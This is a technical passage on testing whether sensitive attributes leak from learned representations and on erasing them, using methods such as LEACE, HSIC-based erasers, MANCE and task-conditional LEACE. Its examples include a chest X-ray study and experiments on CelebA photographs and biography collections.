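*Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two Sample Testing* (Ramdas, Singh and Wasserman, 2016) compares an accuracy test with the best possible test in a simple setting, where the groups follow normal distributions that can differ only in their means. The accuracy test needs more data by a constant factor, which doesn't grow with the length of the vectors. For small differences in long vectors, the paper's formulas imply a factor of about 2.5. However, for the average of the two groups' error rates,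 the formulas use the variance of a single group's rate, which is twice the correct value. Correcting this reduces the factor to √π, or about 1.8.

That factor is the product of two others. Setting aside half of the data to train the classifier contributes √2, or about 1.41, and counting right and wrong answers instead of averaging the classifier's scores contributes 1.25. When the best test has 80% power, a test that splits the data and averages the scores has about 55%, and one that splits the data and counts right answers has about 40%.

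Counting correct classifications seems to lose more sensitivity when only a few cases differ. Cheng and Cloninger (2019), in *Classification Logit Two-sample Testing by Neural Networks*, trained one network and used it for two tests, one based on its accuracy and the other on the difference between the groups' average scores. In one example, the first group followed a standard normal distribution, and the second was the same except that 8% of its cases came from a narrow bump around 3. The score test detected this difference more often than the accuracy test, and its advantage was larger than in the other two examples of this kind that they tried. When the groups differed by a shift in the mean, the two tests performed about equally well.

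Cheng and Cloninger attribute the gap to the sudden jump at the decision boundary, which adds variance to the accuracy test, but this may not fully explain it. They calculated that with perfect scores the two tests would have nearly the same signal-to-noise ratio, 0.271 for the score test and 0.259 for the accuracy test. Part of the gap may arise because a network trained on few cases puts its boundary in the wrong place. Its scores can still be higher on average for cases in the bump, even if none of them crosses the boundary.

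*Better-Than-Chance Classification for Signal Detection* (Rosenblatt and Benjamini, 2016) also found in simulations that accuracy tests detect differences less often than standard multivariate tests. One cause it examines is that accuracy can only change in steps. With 20 test cases, 14 or more right answers occur by chance 5.8% of the time, and 15 or more 2.1% of the time. A test that allows at most 5% false alarms must therefore require 15, which makes it stricter than intended.

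These studies mostly compare accuracy with averaged scores or direct comparisons of the groups, not with cross-entropy. Cross-entropy also uses the scores, but a few confident mistakes can dominate it, so it won't always have the same advantage over accuracy. To find the significance threshold for a score test, the tester can shuffle the group labels of the test cases a few hundred times and recalculate the difference each time, without retraining the network.

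A better statistic can't make up for a poor classifier. *Evaluating Black-Box Classifiers via Stable Adaptive Two-Sample Inference* (2026) shows, for a related test, that the classifier's quality affects the test's power but not its validity. The paper favours cross-fitting, in which each part of the data serves once as the test set while the classifier trains on the rest, because this leaves more data for training.

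### Where accuracy and loss agree

When the adversary is optimal and the two groups are equally large, accuracy and loss always agree on whether there is a leak. Accuracy is exactly 50%, and loss is exactly ln 2 (0.693), only when the representation is independent of the attribute. When the groups are unequal, a balanced accuracy of 50% or a loss equal to the attribute's entropy, H(Z), still occurs only under independence, but plain accuracy can equal the larger group's share even when there is a leak.

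Leaks that give the same accuracy can still differ in loss. If the optimal adversary is 60% accurate, its loss can be anywhere from 0.555 to 0.673. The loss is 0.673 if the adversary is 60% sure about everyone, and 0.555 if it is certain about 20% of people and 50% sure about the rest. Both leaks allow the same parity gap of 20 points, but in the second case one person in five has no privacy.

The two measures disagree because they reward different behaviour. In the family of losses that Kairouz and colleagues study, the best adversary under the logarithmic loss reports the true probabilities, while the best one under the 0-1 loss only names the most likely value. For losses between these two, the best adversary exaggerates by raising each probability to a power α and rescaling the results to add up to one. With α = 2, a true probability of 60% becomes 69%. As α grows, the adversary's answers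 for true probabilities of 60% and 99% both approach 100%, so the difference between them gradually disappears.

### Which measure to report

The best choice depends on what the tester wants to know:

| Question | Measure | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Has the attribute leaked? | Balanced accuracy and rescaled loss of several probes | Either one can prove a leak that the other misses |
| How differently could later classifiers treat the groups? | Balanced accuracy | It translates directly into a parity gap |
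| Could someone be certain about a few people? | Loss, along with the most confident predictions on new cases | Accuracy treats a 51% guess and a certain one alike |
| Is there a small leak that a limited sample might hide? | Difference in average scores, with shuffled labels for comparison | It often has more power than accuracy |
| How much data would a recipient need? | Online code length, or loss at several training sizes | The final accuracy doesn't show how quickly the probe learned |

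A tester who reports loss should give H(Z) next to it, because a loss of 0.26 means the probe learned almost nothing about the chest tube, but would mean it learned a lot about an evenly split attribute. Each figure also needs a margin of error and a description of the probe, since a different kind of probe might have found more information.

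## How far do guarantees against linear classifiers reach?

A guarantee against linear classifiers covers every linear predictor and every convex loss, which no set of probes could do. But it holds exactly only for the data used to compute the edit, and it does not limit nonlinear classifiers, including some built entirely from linear parts. Newer methods have reduced the accuracy of flexible probes to close to chance, but a large enough test still detects the attribute in the output of at least one of these methods.

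### The theorem behind LEACE

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, prove that three conditions are equivalent:

- No linear predictor of the attribute has a lower expected loss than the best constant predictor, for any convex loss.
- All groups have the same average representation.
- Every number in the representation has zero covariance with the attribute.

Covariance measures how much two quantities rise and fall together. Suppose a share π of people have the attribute, and a number in the representation averages μ₁ for them and μ₀ for everyone else. That number's covariance with the attribute is π(1 − π)(μ₁ − μ₀), which is zero exactly when the two averages are equal.

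The earlier argument about a single number extends to vectors. If every group has the same average vector, no linear predictor can have a lower average convex loss than the best constant predictor. A linear predictor gives a vector e the score a·e + b, so its average score in a group with average vector μ is a·μ + b. By Jensen's inequality, its average loss in that group is at least the loss at this average score. When μ is the same for every group, the average score is too, so a constant predictor that always gives that score does at least as well.

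For the other direction, suppose the averages differ. The best constant predictor under cross-entropy assigns every example the probability π, and all its weights are zero. At that point, the gradient of the expected loss with respect to the weights is the average of (π − z)·e, which equals −π(1 − π)(μ₁ − μ₀). This isn't zero, so a small change in the weights gives a linear predictor with lower loss than the best constant one.

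Belrose and colleagues also list an equivalent condition, that every linear classifier treats the groups equally. This can only refer to average scores, not to yes-or-no decisions. The earlier representation with the values 1, −9, −1 and 9 satisfies the theorem, but a classifier that approves everyone with a positive value has a parity gap of 80 points.

### How the edit works

Suppose an edit multiplies each vector by a matrix A and adds a constant. If c is the list of covariances between the original vector and the attribute, the new covariances are Ac, so the edit gives linear guardedness exactly when Ac = 0. Many matrices satisfy this. LEACE uses the one that changes the vectors least, in average squared distance:

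r(e) = e − Σ^(1/2) P Σ^(−1/2) (e − μ).

Here μ is the average vector, Σ is the covariance matrix of the vectors, and P is a projection. The formula has three steps:

1. **Whiten.** Subtract μ and multiply by Σ^(−1/2), so that every direction has variance 1 and different directions are uncorrelated.
2. **Project.** Find the part of the whitened vector that lies along the direction in which the group averages differ.
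3. **Unwhiten.** Multiply that part by Σ^(1/2) to return it to the original scale, and subtract it from the original vector.

For a binary attribute this removes a single direction, even from a vector of several hundred numbers.

An example shows why the whitening matters. Suppose a representation has two numbers, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. The groups have different averages on the first number but not on the second. Earlier methods assumed that the best kind of edit was an orthogonal projection, which here would set the first number to zero for everyone, an average squared change of 1. LEACE replaces the first number with the best linear guess from the second, 0.8 times the second number, so the average squared change is only 0.36. The guess has the same average in each group because the second number does.

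Belrose and colleagues show that three older linear methods can meet the same guarantee with suitable settings. LEACE's advantage is that it does less damage.

### A probe that has to fail

A hospital that applies LEACE must estimate the averages and covariances from a sample. The edit then makes the group averages exactly equal in that sample, and the theorem applies to the sample as if it were the whole population. If the hospital trains a logistic regression probe on the same edited vectors until its loss is as low as possible, the probe learns weights of zero and gives everyone the same score. Its AUROC is then exactly 0.5, because AUROC counts ties as half. He et al. point out that this result holds by construction and so provides no evidence about new data. The probe's AUROC would be 0.5 even if a small neural network could predict the attribute perfectly from the same vectors.

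They measured the difference on CelebA, a set of 202,599 celebrity photographs labeled for 40 attributes, such as smiling. They used four public image encoders (CLIP, SigLIP, DINOv2 and MAE) and 85 pairs of attributes, with one attribute in each pair as the task and the other as the one to remove. They fitted LEACE on one set of people, trained the probes on a second and tested them on a third. The ranges below cover the four encoders, with results averaged over the pairs.

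| Probe, after LEACE | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Linear, trained and scored on the data used to fit LEACE | 0.5 in every case |
| Linear, new people | 0.538–0.554 |
| Neural network, new people | 0.863–0.903 |

Sampling error probably explains the second row. An eraser that estimates the group averages from a sample removes a slightly wrong direction, so a small difference between the averages remains in the population. He and colleagues show that the square of this difference, in whitened units, grows in proportion to the number of dimensions divided by the number of cases. Here the vectors have 768 dimensions, and the eraser was fitted on about 93,000 images. If half of the images had the attribute, the remaining difference would be about 0.18 standard deviations. With normally distributed scores, a linear probe using the right direction would then reach an AUROC of about 0.55.

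More data would bring the linear probe's accuracy closer to 0.5, but not the neural network's. The theorem guarantees only that the groups have the same average, so they can still differ in spread, in how their numbers vary together, or in any other respect.

In *MANCE*, Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) applied LEACE to the internal vectors of 13 language models, for three concepts each. A new neural network could still predict the concept, with accuracy averaging 18.6 percentage points above that of always guessing the larger group. When they also removed the two directions in which the groups' covariances differed most, the excess fell to 8.9 points. About half of the excess after LEACE therefore seems to have come from differences in covariance, and the rest from something more complicated.

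### A nonlinear classifier made of linear parts

A recipient who uses only linear layers can still get past linear guardedness. A classifier with many possible answers usually ends in a softmax layer, which computes one linear score for each answer and turns the scores into probabilities. Ravfogel and colleagues show that when there are more than two answers, such a layer can recover a concept after linear erasure. Some researchers had argued that it could not, because the scores are linear.

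Their example is a representation with two numbers, x and y, whose values form four clusters, one in each quadrant of the plane. Suppose the clusters are equally large and equally far from the center. The attribute is 1 where x and y have the same sign and 0 where they have opposite signs. Both groups average zero, so the representation is linearly guarded. Now take a classifier with four answers and these scores:

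| Answer | Score | Score at the point (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x + y | 3 |
| 2 | −x + y | −1 |
| 3 | −x − y | −3 |
| 4 | x − y | 1 |

Each score has the same average in both groups, as the theorem requires. But the highest score always identifies the quadrant, and the quadrant determines the attribute. Someone who sees only the classifier's answers can therefore tell that answers 1 and 3 mean Z = 1 and answers 2 and 4 mean Z = 0. Ravfogel and colleagues extend this to any arrangement in which flat boundaries divide the space into regions that each contain only one value of the attribute.

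They also tested it on Bias in Bios, a collection of short biographies labeled by gender and by one of 28 professions. They took vectors from the language model BERT and removed gender with RLACE, an older linear method that trains a projection against a linear adversary. The accuracy of linear probes for gender was then at most 2% above the share of the larger group. Next they trained two linear models in sequence, the first to sort each vector into one of several categories and the second to guess gender from the category alone. With 4 to 8 categories, the pair recovered almost all the information about gender.

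The first model in this experiment was built only to reveal gender, so the result proves that a leaking classifier exists, but not that an ordinary classifier that chooses among 28 professions would leak as much. In a related test with two professions at a time, classifiers trained to predict the profession revealed much less about gender than classifiers trained to reveal gender.

For a hospital that releases its vectors, the relevant case is a recipient who deliberately tries to recover the removed information. Two linear models with a choice of category in between amount to a neural network with 4 to 8 hidden units, which any recipient can train.

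### Measuring nonlinear dependence

To protect against such recipients, an eraser needs a measure that is zero only when no function of the vector reveals anything about the attribute. Akbari and colleagues' Obliviator and Simai and colleagues' encoder-decoder both use the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). LEACE removes covariance between the attribute and the numbers in the vector, while HSIC also counts covariance between functions of the attribute and functions of the vector.

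The definition starts with a kernel, a formula for how similar two vectors are. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel,

k(e, e′) = exp(−‖e − e′‖² / τ²),

which is 1 for identical vectors and close to 0 for distant ones. The kernel determines a family of smooth functions f of the vector, and a second kernel does the same for functions g of the attribute. Among functions of a fixed size, find the pair f and g with the largest covariance, σ₁. Then find the largest covariance among pairs at right angles to the first, σ₂, and so on. HSIC is the sum of the squares, σ₁² + σ₂² + …. With Gaussian kernels, its true value is zero only if the representation and the attribute are independent.

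Nobody has to search for these functions in practice. From n cases, the estimate is

(1/n²) · trace(K H L H),

where K contains the similarities between all pairs of vectors, L contains those between their attribute values, and H is a matrix that subtracts averages. For a binary attribute, let the second similarity be 1 for people in the same group and 0 otherwise. HSIC then equals 2π²(1 − π)²·D, where

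D = (average similarity within group 1) + (average similarity within group 0) − 2 · (average similarity between the groups).

The Gaussian kernel detects a group difference that a linear kernel misses in the earlier representation, which is always 0 for one group and −1 or +1, equally often, for the other. With τ = 1, the average similarity is 1 within the first group, 0.51 within the second and 0.37 between them, so D is about 0.77. With a linear kernel, which multiplies the two numbers, D is the squared difference between the group averages, which is zero.

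The size of HSIC is harder to interpret than the fact that it isn't zero. Dividing every number in this example by 10 lowers D from 0.77 to 0.0003, but a probe can still identify everyone's group. An encoder could learn to lower HSIC this way without removing any information. Simai and colleagues therefore scale every vector to the same length before computing HSIC, and adjust τ to the typical distance between vectors.

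### Why a linear eraser in kernel space isn't enough

A kernel corresponds to a way of turning each vector into a longer list of features, such as the squares and products of its entries. Several older methods apply a linear eraser to that list. Akbari and colleagues explain that this protects only against linear classifiers that use the new features.

The same small example shows the problem if each number x is turned into two features, x and x². The groups have the same average on x but not on x², and the two features are uncorrelated, so LEACE sets x² to the same value for everyone and leaves x unchanged. A linear classifier then learns nothing about the groups from the edited features, but a nonlinear one can square x again and identify every member of both groups.

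Obliviator avoids this by measuring HSIC on the encoder's output. If the true HSIC of that output were zero, no further function could recover the attribute. No formula gives the best encoder for this goal, so Akbari and colleagues use a series of small encoders. Each one also learns to keep its output dependent on the original vector and, if labels exist, on the task. After each round, they recombine the output's features to make the useful information easier for the next encoder to find, using only combinations that have no covariance with the attribute.

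### How researchers test nonlinear erasers

All three recent methods face new nonlinear probes, but the tests differ in how they treat damage to the rest of the representation.

Akbari and colleagues probe the vectors with several nonlinear classifiers after each round of removal and report the highest accuracy. They continue until that accuracy is close to the share of the larger group. On BERT vectors, they reached that level for gender in the biographies and for race in two collections of tweets, while the best competing methods left accuracy 8 to 14 points above it. They also plot accuracy on the task against accuracy on the attribute for every round, which shows how much task accuracy is lost with each further step of removal.

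Simai and colleagues train their encoder-decoder once for each strength of the penalty on dependence. They train their main probe, which has five hidden layers, three times and keep the highest score. In the biographies, always guessing the larger gender group is right 53.7% of the time. When probes could predict gender with about 56% accuracy, they could still predict profession with 74% accuracy from Simai and colleagues' vectors. At the same gender accuracy, they predicted profession with 56% accuracy from Obliviator's vectors, or 61% when Obliviator could use the profession labels. Accuracy on profession from the original vectors was about 80%. Simai and colleagues trained every method with five random seeds and reported the seed with the best trade-off, which probably makes every method look a little better than it would in a typical run.

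MANCE, the method of Avitan and colleagues, starts from the idea that real inputs produce vectors in only a small part of the space, and that an edit does less harm if it stays there. It repeats three steps:

1. Use a neural probe to find the direction in which a small change to the vector would most affect the guess about the concept.
2. Find the nearest unedited vectors and the main directions in which they vary.
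3. Move the vector along the part of the first direction that these neighbors support, by no more than a fraction of the distance to them.

The method retrains its probe every eight rounds. A version called MANCE++ first applies LEACE and removes the two covariance directions.

To limit damage from removal, Avitan and colleagues chose a control for each concept, such as profession when they removed gender, and allowed accuracy on the control to fall by at most 1, 3, 5 or 10 points. They then trained a new network with 128 hidden units to find the removed concept. The table shows how many points its accuracy was above the larger group's share, averaged over the combinations of model and concept that met the limit. The last column gives the number of combinations within half a point of that share.

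| Method | 1-point limit | 10-point limit | At chance, 10-point limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 18.3 | 18.6 | 5 of 39 |
| Obliviator | 4.3 | 2.7 | 17 of 39 |
| MANCE++ | 1.6 | 0.0 | 35 of 39 |

MANCE++ met the strictest limit in 33 of the 39 cases, so its average at that limit excludes the other six, which were probably difficult. The paper gives conflicting figures for Obliviator. In one table, it is within the 1-point limit in all 39 cases, with an average leak of 4.3 points. In another, it is within the limit in only 13 cases, with no leak. Either way, it reached chance in 13 cases.

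Gender was the hardest of the three concepts to remove, since it is correlated with profession. MANCE++ reduced the probe's accuracy to chance for only 3 of the 13 language models with a 1-point limit, but for 12 with a 5-point limit. Obliviator did so for none under either limit. For sycophancy, linear methods already removed enough that the probe could not detect it.

A probe's accuracy on its training cases helps a tester interpret such results. A large network can usually memorize arbitrary labels as long as the vectors are all different. If a probe fits its training cases perfectly but scores 50% on new ones, it had enough capacity but found no pattern that applied to the new ones. If it can't fit even the training cases, either its training went wrong or the edit made many people's vectors nearly identical. A tester can check the first explanation by training the same probe on the unedited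 vectors.

### Do these tests establish full erasure?

Akbari and colleagues use "full erasure" to mean that the probes' accuracy has fallen to the larger group's share of the data. They say this is expected because their method, Obliviator, drives HSIC towards zero, and zero HSIC is equivalent to independence. But that equivalence holds for the true HSIC, and Obliviator lowers only an estimate from a training sample.

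Using plain accuracy also weakens the evidence. In one of the two tweet collections, 63.1% of tweets belong to the larger group. Even if the best possible classifier were exactly 63.1% accurate, its balanced accuracy could be as high as 71%. For gender in the biographies, where the groups are closer in size, the equivalent figure is 57%.

The problem is worse for some of the 80 image tests in which Avitan and colleagues removed CelebA attributes. In He and colleagues' sample, 6 of the 40 attributes applied to fewer than 5% of the images. If 5% of images have an attribute, a classifier with a plain accuracy of 95% can have a balanced accuracy of 97%. Each of Avitan and colleagues' tests also had only 300 images, so only about 15 images would show such an attribute.

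Avitan and colleagues' text results have a different weakness: they chose which version to report using the test data. MANCE++ produces a new version of the vectors in each round, and they report the one whose probe came closest to chance, among those within the limit. With 2,400 test cases, the standard error of an accuracy near 50% is about one point, twice the margin they allow for counting a result as "at chance". If every version had a true leak of one point, a single test would land within half a point of chance about 24% of the time, but the best of ten independent tests would do so about 94% of the time. The real tests share the same cases, so the effect is smaller, but it can still make a leak of a point or two look like none. The gap between MANCE++ and LEACE is far too large for this effect to explain. Avitan and colleagues describe their results as measurements with one fixed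 kind of probe, not as guarantees.

That probe is also similar to the one that MANCE learns to defeat. Xu and colleagues' experiments with different families of classifiers suggest that this is the kind least likely to find what remains. Simai and colleagues attacked their own vectors with three additional kinds:

| Probe | Gender, biographies | Race, tweets (mention task) | Race, tweets (sentiment task) |
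|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the larger group | 53.7% | 50.1% | 63.1% |
| Neural network with four layers | 55.6% | 52.9% | 64.1% |
| Support vector machine, Gaussian kernel | 54.3% | 56.0% | 63.8% |
| Nearest neighbors | 56.8% | 57.3% | 62.4% |

The last method simply gives each vector the most common label among the training vectors closest to it, yet it was more accurate than the neural network in two of the three cases. The groups in the middle column are almost equal in size, so an accuracy of 57.3% means some classifier can have a parity gap of about 15 points. From the neural network's 52.9% alone, a tester could have shown a gap of only about 6 points.

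Another experiment by Simai and colleagues shows that a new probe can miss information. They tested an older edit that gives vectors from toxic text the same average and covariance as vectors from other text. New probes detected toxicity with 86.8% accuracy in the original vectors and 71.3% after the edit. The edit is a reversible formula, and when they reversed it, accuracy rose to 84.9%. Reversing a formula can't add information, so the probes had missed much of what was still in the edited vectors. LEACE isn't reversible because it deletes a direction, but a low probe score after a nonlinear edit could also mean that the probe missed information.

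The strongest evidence against full erasure comes from a test that needs no probe. Simai and colleagues computed HSIC on tweets that had played no part in training, then shuffled the race labels 500 times and recomputed it each time. If the real value is higher than 95% of the shuffled ones, the test rejects independence. They repeated this on 20 separate samples of each size:

| Vectors | 1,000 tweets | 2,000 tweets | 5,000 tweets |
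|---|---|---|---|
| Original BERT vectors, either task | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| After erasure, mention task | 0 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| After erasure, sentiment task | 0 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 10 of 20 |

If the vectors were independent of race, the test would reject independence by chance in about one sample in 20, and the probability of ten or more rejections would be roughly one in 90 million. Both sets of vectors therefore still contain information about race, although HSIC fell by a factor of at least 67. With samples of 1,000, the researchers would not have detected it.

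This result is consistent with their theory. The proof that a representation can be independent of the attribute and still keep all other information assumes perfect independence and perfect reconstruction, and Simai and colleagues say that training on a finite sample may achieve neither.

A hospital could easily miss a leak as small as the one in the tweets. A fifth of the Dunedin X-rays, for example, is only about 3,850 images, 285 of them with a chest tube.

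## What does a probe show when the attribute is correlated with the task?

When the attribute is correlated with the task label, a probe can predict the attribute by predicting the task label. A high score therefore doesn't prove that the representation contains any further information about the attribute, and a low score doesn't prove that it contains none. In one test on the Dunedin X-rays, a probe for chest tubes did worse on edited vectors than a person who knew only the diagnosis, but the vectors still helped to show which patients with the same diagnosis had a tube.

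### What the diagnosis alone reveals

Suppose a clinic knows who has a pneumothorax but has no vectors. It can still guess who has a tube by giving every patient with a pneumothorax a score of 1 and everyone else a score of 0. To find the AUROC of this score, pick one random patient with a tube and one without. Write π₁ for the share of tube patients who have a pneumothorax and π₀ for the share among the others. The score ranks the pair correctly with probability π₁(1 − π₀) and gives a tie, which counts as half, with probability π₁π₀ + (1 − π₁)(1 − π₀). Adding these up gives

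AUROC = π₁(1 − π₀) + ½[π₁π₀ + (1 − π₁)(1 − π₀)] = ½ + ½(π₁ − π₀).

The difference π₁ − π₀ is usually written β:

β = P(W = 1 | Z = 1) − P(W = 1 | Z = 0).

If β is negative, the clinic can reverse its scores, so the best AUROC from the task label alone (the label-only ceiling) is ½ + |β|/2. For the Dunedin images, β is about 0.77 and the ceiling is 0.886.

The ceiling also applies to people who have the vectors, if there is no conditional leakage. When two patients have the same diagnosis and only one has the tube, any score computed from the vectors is then no better than chance at picking out that patient. For two patients with different diagnoses, let A be the probability that the one with the pneumothorax gets the higher score. The AUROC for the tube is then ½ + β(A − ½), as He and colleagues show, and this can't exceed the ceiling because A is between 0 and 1. An AUROC above the ceiling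 therefore proves conditional leakage, but a lower one doesn't show whether there is any.

### Comparing patients with the same diagnosis

Conditional AUROC measures conditional leakage more directly. The tester calculates one AUROC among patients with a pneumothorax and another among patients without one, then averages the two, weighting each by its number of pairs of one patient with a tube and one without. The Dunedin data have 1,253 × 1,943 (2.4 million) such pairs among patients with a pneumothorax and 170 × 15,871 (2.7 million) among patients without one.

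The ordinary AUROC mixes these 5.1 million pairs with 20.2 million others in which the two patients have different diagnoses. It therefore depends mostly on how well the probe detects the diagnosis. An edit that makes the diagnosis harder to detect can lower the ordinary AUROC a lot, even if tubes remain just as easy to detect among patients with the same diagnosis.

A representation can even be completely independent of the attribute and still reveal it to anyone who knows the task label. Suppose W and Z are two separate fair coin tosses, and the representation E is their exclusive-or, which is 1 when they differ and 0 when they match:

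| W | Z | E |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

The four rows are equally likely. Z is 0 or 1 with equal probability whatever E is, so the optimal adversary is right half the time. But someone who also knows W can always work out Z, because Z equals E when W is 0 and the opposite of E when W is 1. The best conditional AUROC is therefore 1, although β is zero and the ceiling is 0.5. This matters in practice because a hospital that wants others to train pneumothorax detectors may well release the diagnoses along with the vectors.

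The same example shows how a conditional test can fail. A linear probe that receives both E and W applies the same weight to E for every value of W. Its AUROC is 1 for one value of W and 0 for the other, so the average is 0.5. Testers should use a nonlinear probe or train a separate probe for each task class, and report the AUROC for each class.

### The chest X-ray study

He and colleagues measured both kinds of AUROC on the Dunedin images. Their main encoder was RAD-DINO, trained on other chest X-rays. As with CelebA, they used separate groups of people to fit LEACE, train the attackers and test them. One attacker received only the vector, and the other also received the true diagnosis. For each attacker, they tried a logistic regression and a neural network and kept whichever did better on validation data.

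They also tested a variant of LEACE that works within each diagnosis, called task-conditional LEACE or TC-LEACE. The table gives AUROCs for all three versions of the vectors:

| Classifier | Original | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tube, all patients, vector only | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube, same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Tube, same diagnosis, logistic regression only | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
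| Pneumothorax, linear | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Pneumothorax, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

After LEACE, the vectors passed two common checks. A linear probe had an AUROC of 0.5 on the data used to fit LEACE, as it must, and the attack on all patients reached 0.804, below the ceiling of 0.886. But the conditional AUROC was 0.771 (95% interval 0.744 to 0.797). When He and colleagues shuffled the tube labels within each diagnosis to see what chance alone could produce, the conditional AUROC stayed below 0.578 in nearly all runs.

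The neural network that detected pneumothorax was trained without tube labels, but its scores ranked patients by tube status with an AUROC of 0.880, making them a better attack than the one that scored 0.804. The network had about four times as much training data as the attacker, which may explain the difference. Limited training data probably also makes the conditional figure understate the leak. Given how He and colleagues divided the data, each attacker trained on only about 25 images that showed a tube but no pneumothorax.

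Two other encoders gave the same pattern. On the CelebA photographs, conditional AUROC after LEACE was between 0.860 and 0.900 for all four encoders, but ordinary AUROC averaged only about 0.003 higher. Most of the attribute pairs there were weakly associated, and the choice between the two measures matters mainly when the association is strong.

### Why one edit can't meet both standards

LEACE gives patients with and without tubes the same average vector. A conditional version of this guarantee would give them the same average within each diagnosis. When the tube and the diagnosis are correlated, no edit can satisfy both guarantees unless it also removes the linear information about the diagnosis.

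To see why, suppose a linear score's average depends only on the diagnosis and is g₁ with a pneumothorax and g₀ without one. The average is then g₀ + π₁(g₁ − g₀) for patients with a tube and g₀ + π₀(g₁ − g₀) for the others, a difference of β(g₁ − g₀). The LEACE guarantee requires this difference to be zero. Since β isn't zero, g₁ must equal g₀, so the average score is the same for both diagnoses.

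Suppose the score averages 1 for patients with a pneumothorax and 0 for those without. Patients with a tube then average 0.88 and the others 0.11. An edit that lowers every tube patient's score by 0.77 closes this gap and keeps the two diagnoses one unit apart within each group. Patients with both a pneumothorax and a tube now average 0.23, hardly more than the 0 for patients with neither. Among patients with the same diagnosis, those with a tube now have lower scores, so the score can be used to identify them.

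The X-ray study shows this effect. On the original vectors, a linear detector distinguished untreated pneumothorax from images with neither a pneumothorax nor a tube with an AUROC of 0.886. When the pneumothorax had a tube, the AUROC was 0.949. After LEACE, the figures fell to 0.808 and 0.614. Pairs of patients who differed in tube status accounted for 73% of the linear detector's overall loss in AUROC.

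An older defence, orthogonalization, made the conditional leak worse. It calculates the difference between the average vectors of patients with and without a tube, then subtracts that difference according to each patient's own tube status. Much of the difference comes from pneumothorax, so the subtraction shifts tube patients away from others with the same diagnosis. Orthogonalization raised a neural network's conditional AUROC from 0.877 on the original vectors to 0.944 with RAD-DINO, and from 0.803 to 0.946 with BiomedCLIP, an encoder trained on biomedical images and text.

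The same conflict applies to nonlinear erasers. He and colleagues prove that if a representation is independent of an attribute correlated with the task, any score computed from it that still gives information about the task must depend on the attribute within at least one task class. Even a perfect version of Obliviator would therefore leave conditional leakage in any vectors that remained useful for diagnosis.

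### The cost of full independence

Full independence also limits how useful the vectors can be. Zhao, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning*, calculated the limit for a binary task and attribute, assuming that the original input determines both. The most information about the task that an independent representation can keep is

H(W) − |β| · H(Z).

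For the Dunedin images, at most 0.450 − 0.77 × 0.264 = 0.246 nats of information about the diagnosis can remain, so at least 45% of it must be lost.

A release that gives each patient one of three messages would reach this limit:

| Message | Patients with a tube | Patients without a tube |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 155, all with a pneumothorax | 1,943, all with a pneumothorax |
| "Maybe" | 1,098, all with a pneumothorax | 13,743, none with a pneumothorax |
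| "No" | 170, none with a pneumothorax | 2,128, none with a pneumothorax |

In both groups, with and without a tube, about 11% of patients get "yes", 77% get "maybe" and 12% get "no", so the message is independent of the tube. "Yes" and "no" determine the diagnosis. "Maybe" covers 1,098 images with a pneumothorax and 13,743 without one, and nobody can separate them without also separating patients by tube status. The message also has severe conditional leakage, since every patient with a pneumothorax and a "maybe" has a tube.

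Zhao and colleagues also solve the opposite problem, in which the representation must keep all the information about the task. Such a representation must contain at least I(W; Z) of information about the attribute. In this example, that is 0.104 nats, or 39% of the uncertainty about the tube.

In the X-ray study, the neural network's AUROC for pneumothorax fell by only 0.021 after LEACE. This is consistent with the limit, because the edited vectors still depend strongly on the tube.

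### Protecting the task signal

*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) presents a method intended to reduce the damage to the task. The method, SPLINCE (originally called SPLICE), gives the same guarantee as LEACE but also leaves the covariance between the representation and the task label unchanged. Among the linear edits that meet both conditions, it makes the smallest change.

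SPLINCE has no advantage over LEACE for a recipient who trains a new linear classifier without regularization (a penalty on large weights). Both methods delete the same direction and differ only in where they put the remaining information. Holstege and colleagues prove that an invertible linear formula turns one set of edited vectors into the other, so the new classifier makes the same predictions from either. For the same reason, someone with unlimited probes can learn at least as much about the attribute after SPLINCE as after LEACE. On the X-rays, He and colleagues found that retrained linear classifiers differed by at most 0.009 in AUROC between the two methods.

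SPLINCE is more useful when the next layer stays fixed, as in a language model. Holstege and colleagues gave Llama models prompts about people in various professions and measured how much the odds of "he" over "she" depended on stereotypes (a plumber is probably a man) and on facts (a waitress is a woman). In Llama 2 7B, a one-unit rise in the stereotype score originally multiplied the odds by 3.6. LEACE and SPLINCE both reduced this multiplier to about 0.8, where 1 would mean no effect. The multiplier for factual gender went from 15.7 to 12.1 with LEACE and to 24.3 with SPLINCE. In Llama 3 8B, it fell from 19.0 to 7.7 with LEACE and to 13.4 with SPLINCE. SPLINCE kept more of the factual signal than LEACE in both models, but it still changed how strongly the models used that signal. Holstege and colleagues say they have no theory of when preserving the covariance is the best choice.

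### Erasing within each diagnosis

TC-LEACE does not provide the overall guarantee. A hospital uses its tube and diagnosis labels to find the difference, within each diagnosis, between the average vectors of patients with and without a tube. It then removes the directions of these differences, at most two, using a single formula that can be applied to a new vector without labels. After the removal, patients with the same diagnosis in the data used to fit the formula have the same average vector whether or not they have a tube.

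On the X-rays, TC-LEACE cut the linear pneumothorax detector's loss in AUROC from 0.176 to 0.042. It didn't improve privacy in the main experiment, where the conditional AUROC was 0.767, compared with 0.771 for LEACE. In a test on all patients, TC-LEACE would look worse than LEACE (0.857 against 0.804) because it is designed to keep the link between the tube and the diagnosis.

After TC-LEACE, recipients can still infer whether a patient has a tube from the diagnosis, and nonlinear probes can still detect the tube within a diagnosis. The guarantee is also only approximate for new patients. Among patients without a pneumothorax, a logistic regression reached 0.651 after TC-LEACE and 0.608 after LEACE. He and colleagues had only about 100 tube images in that group to estimate a direction in a 768-dimensional space.

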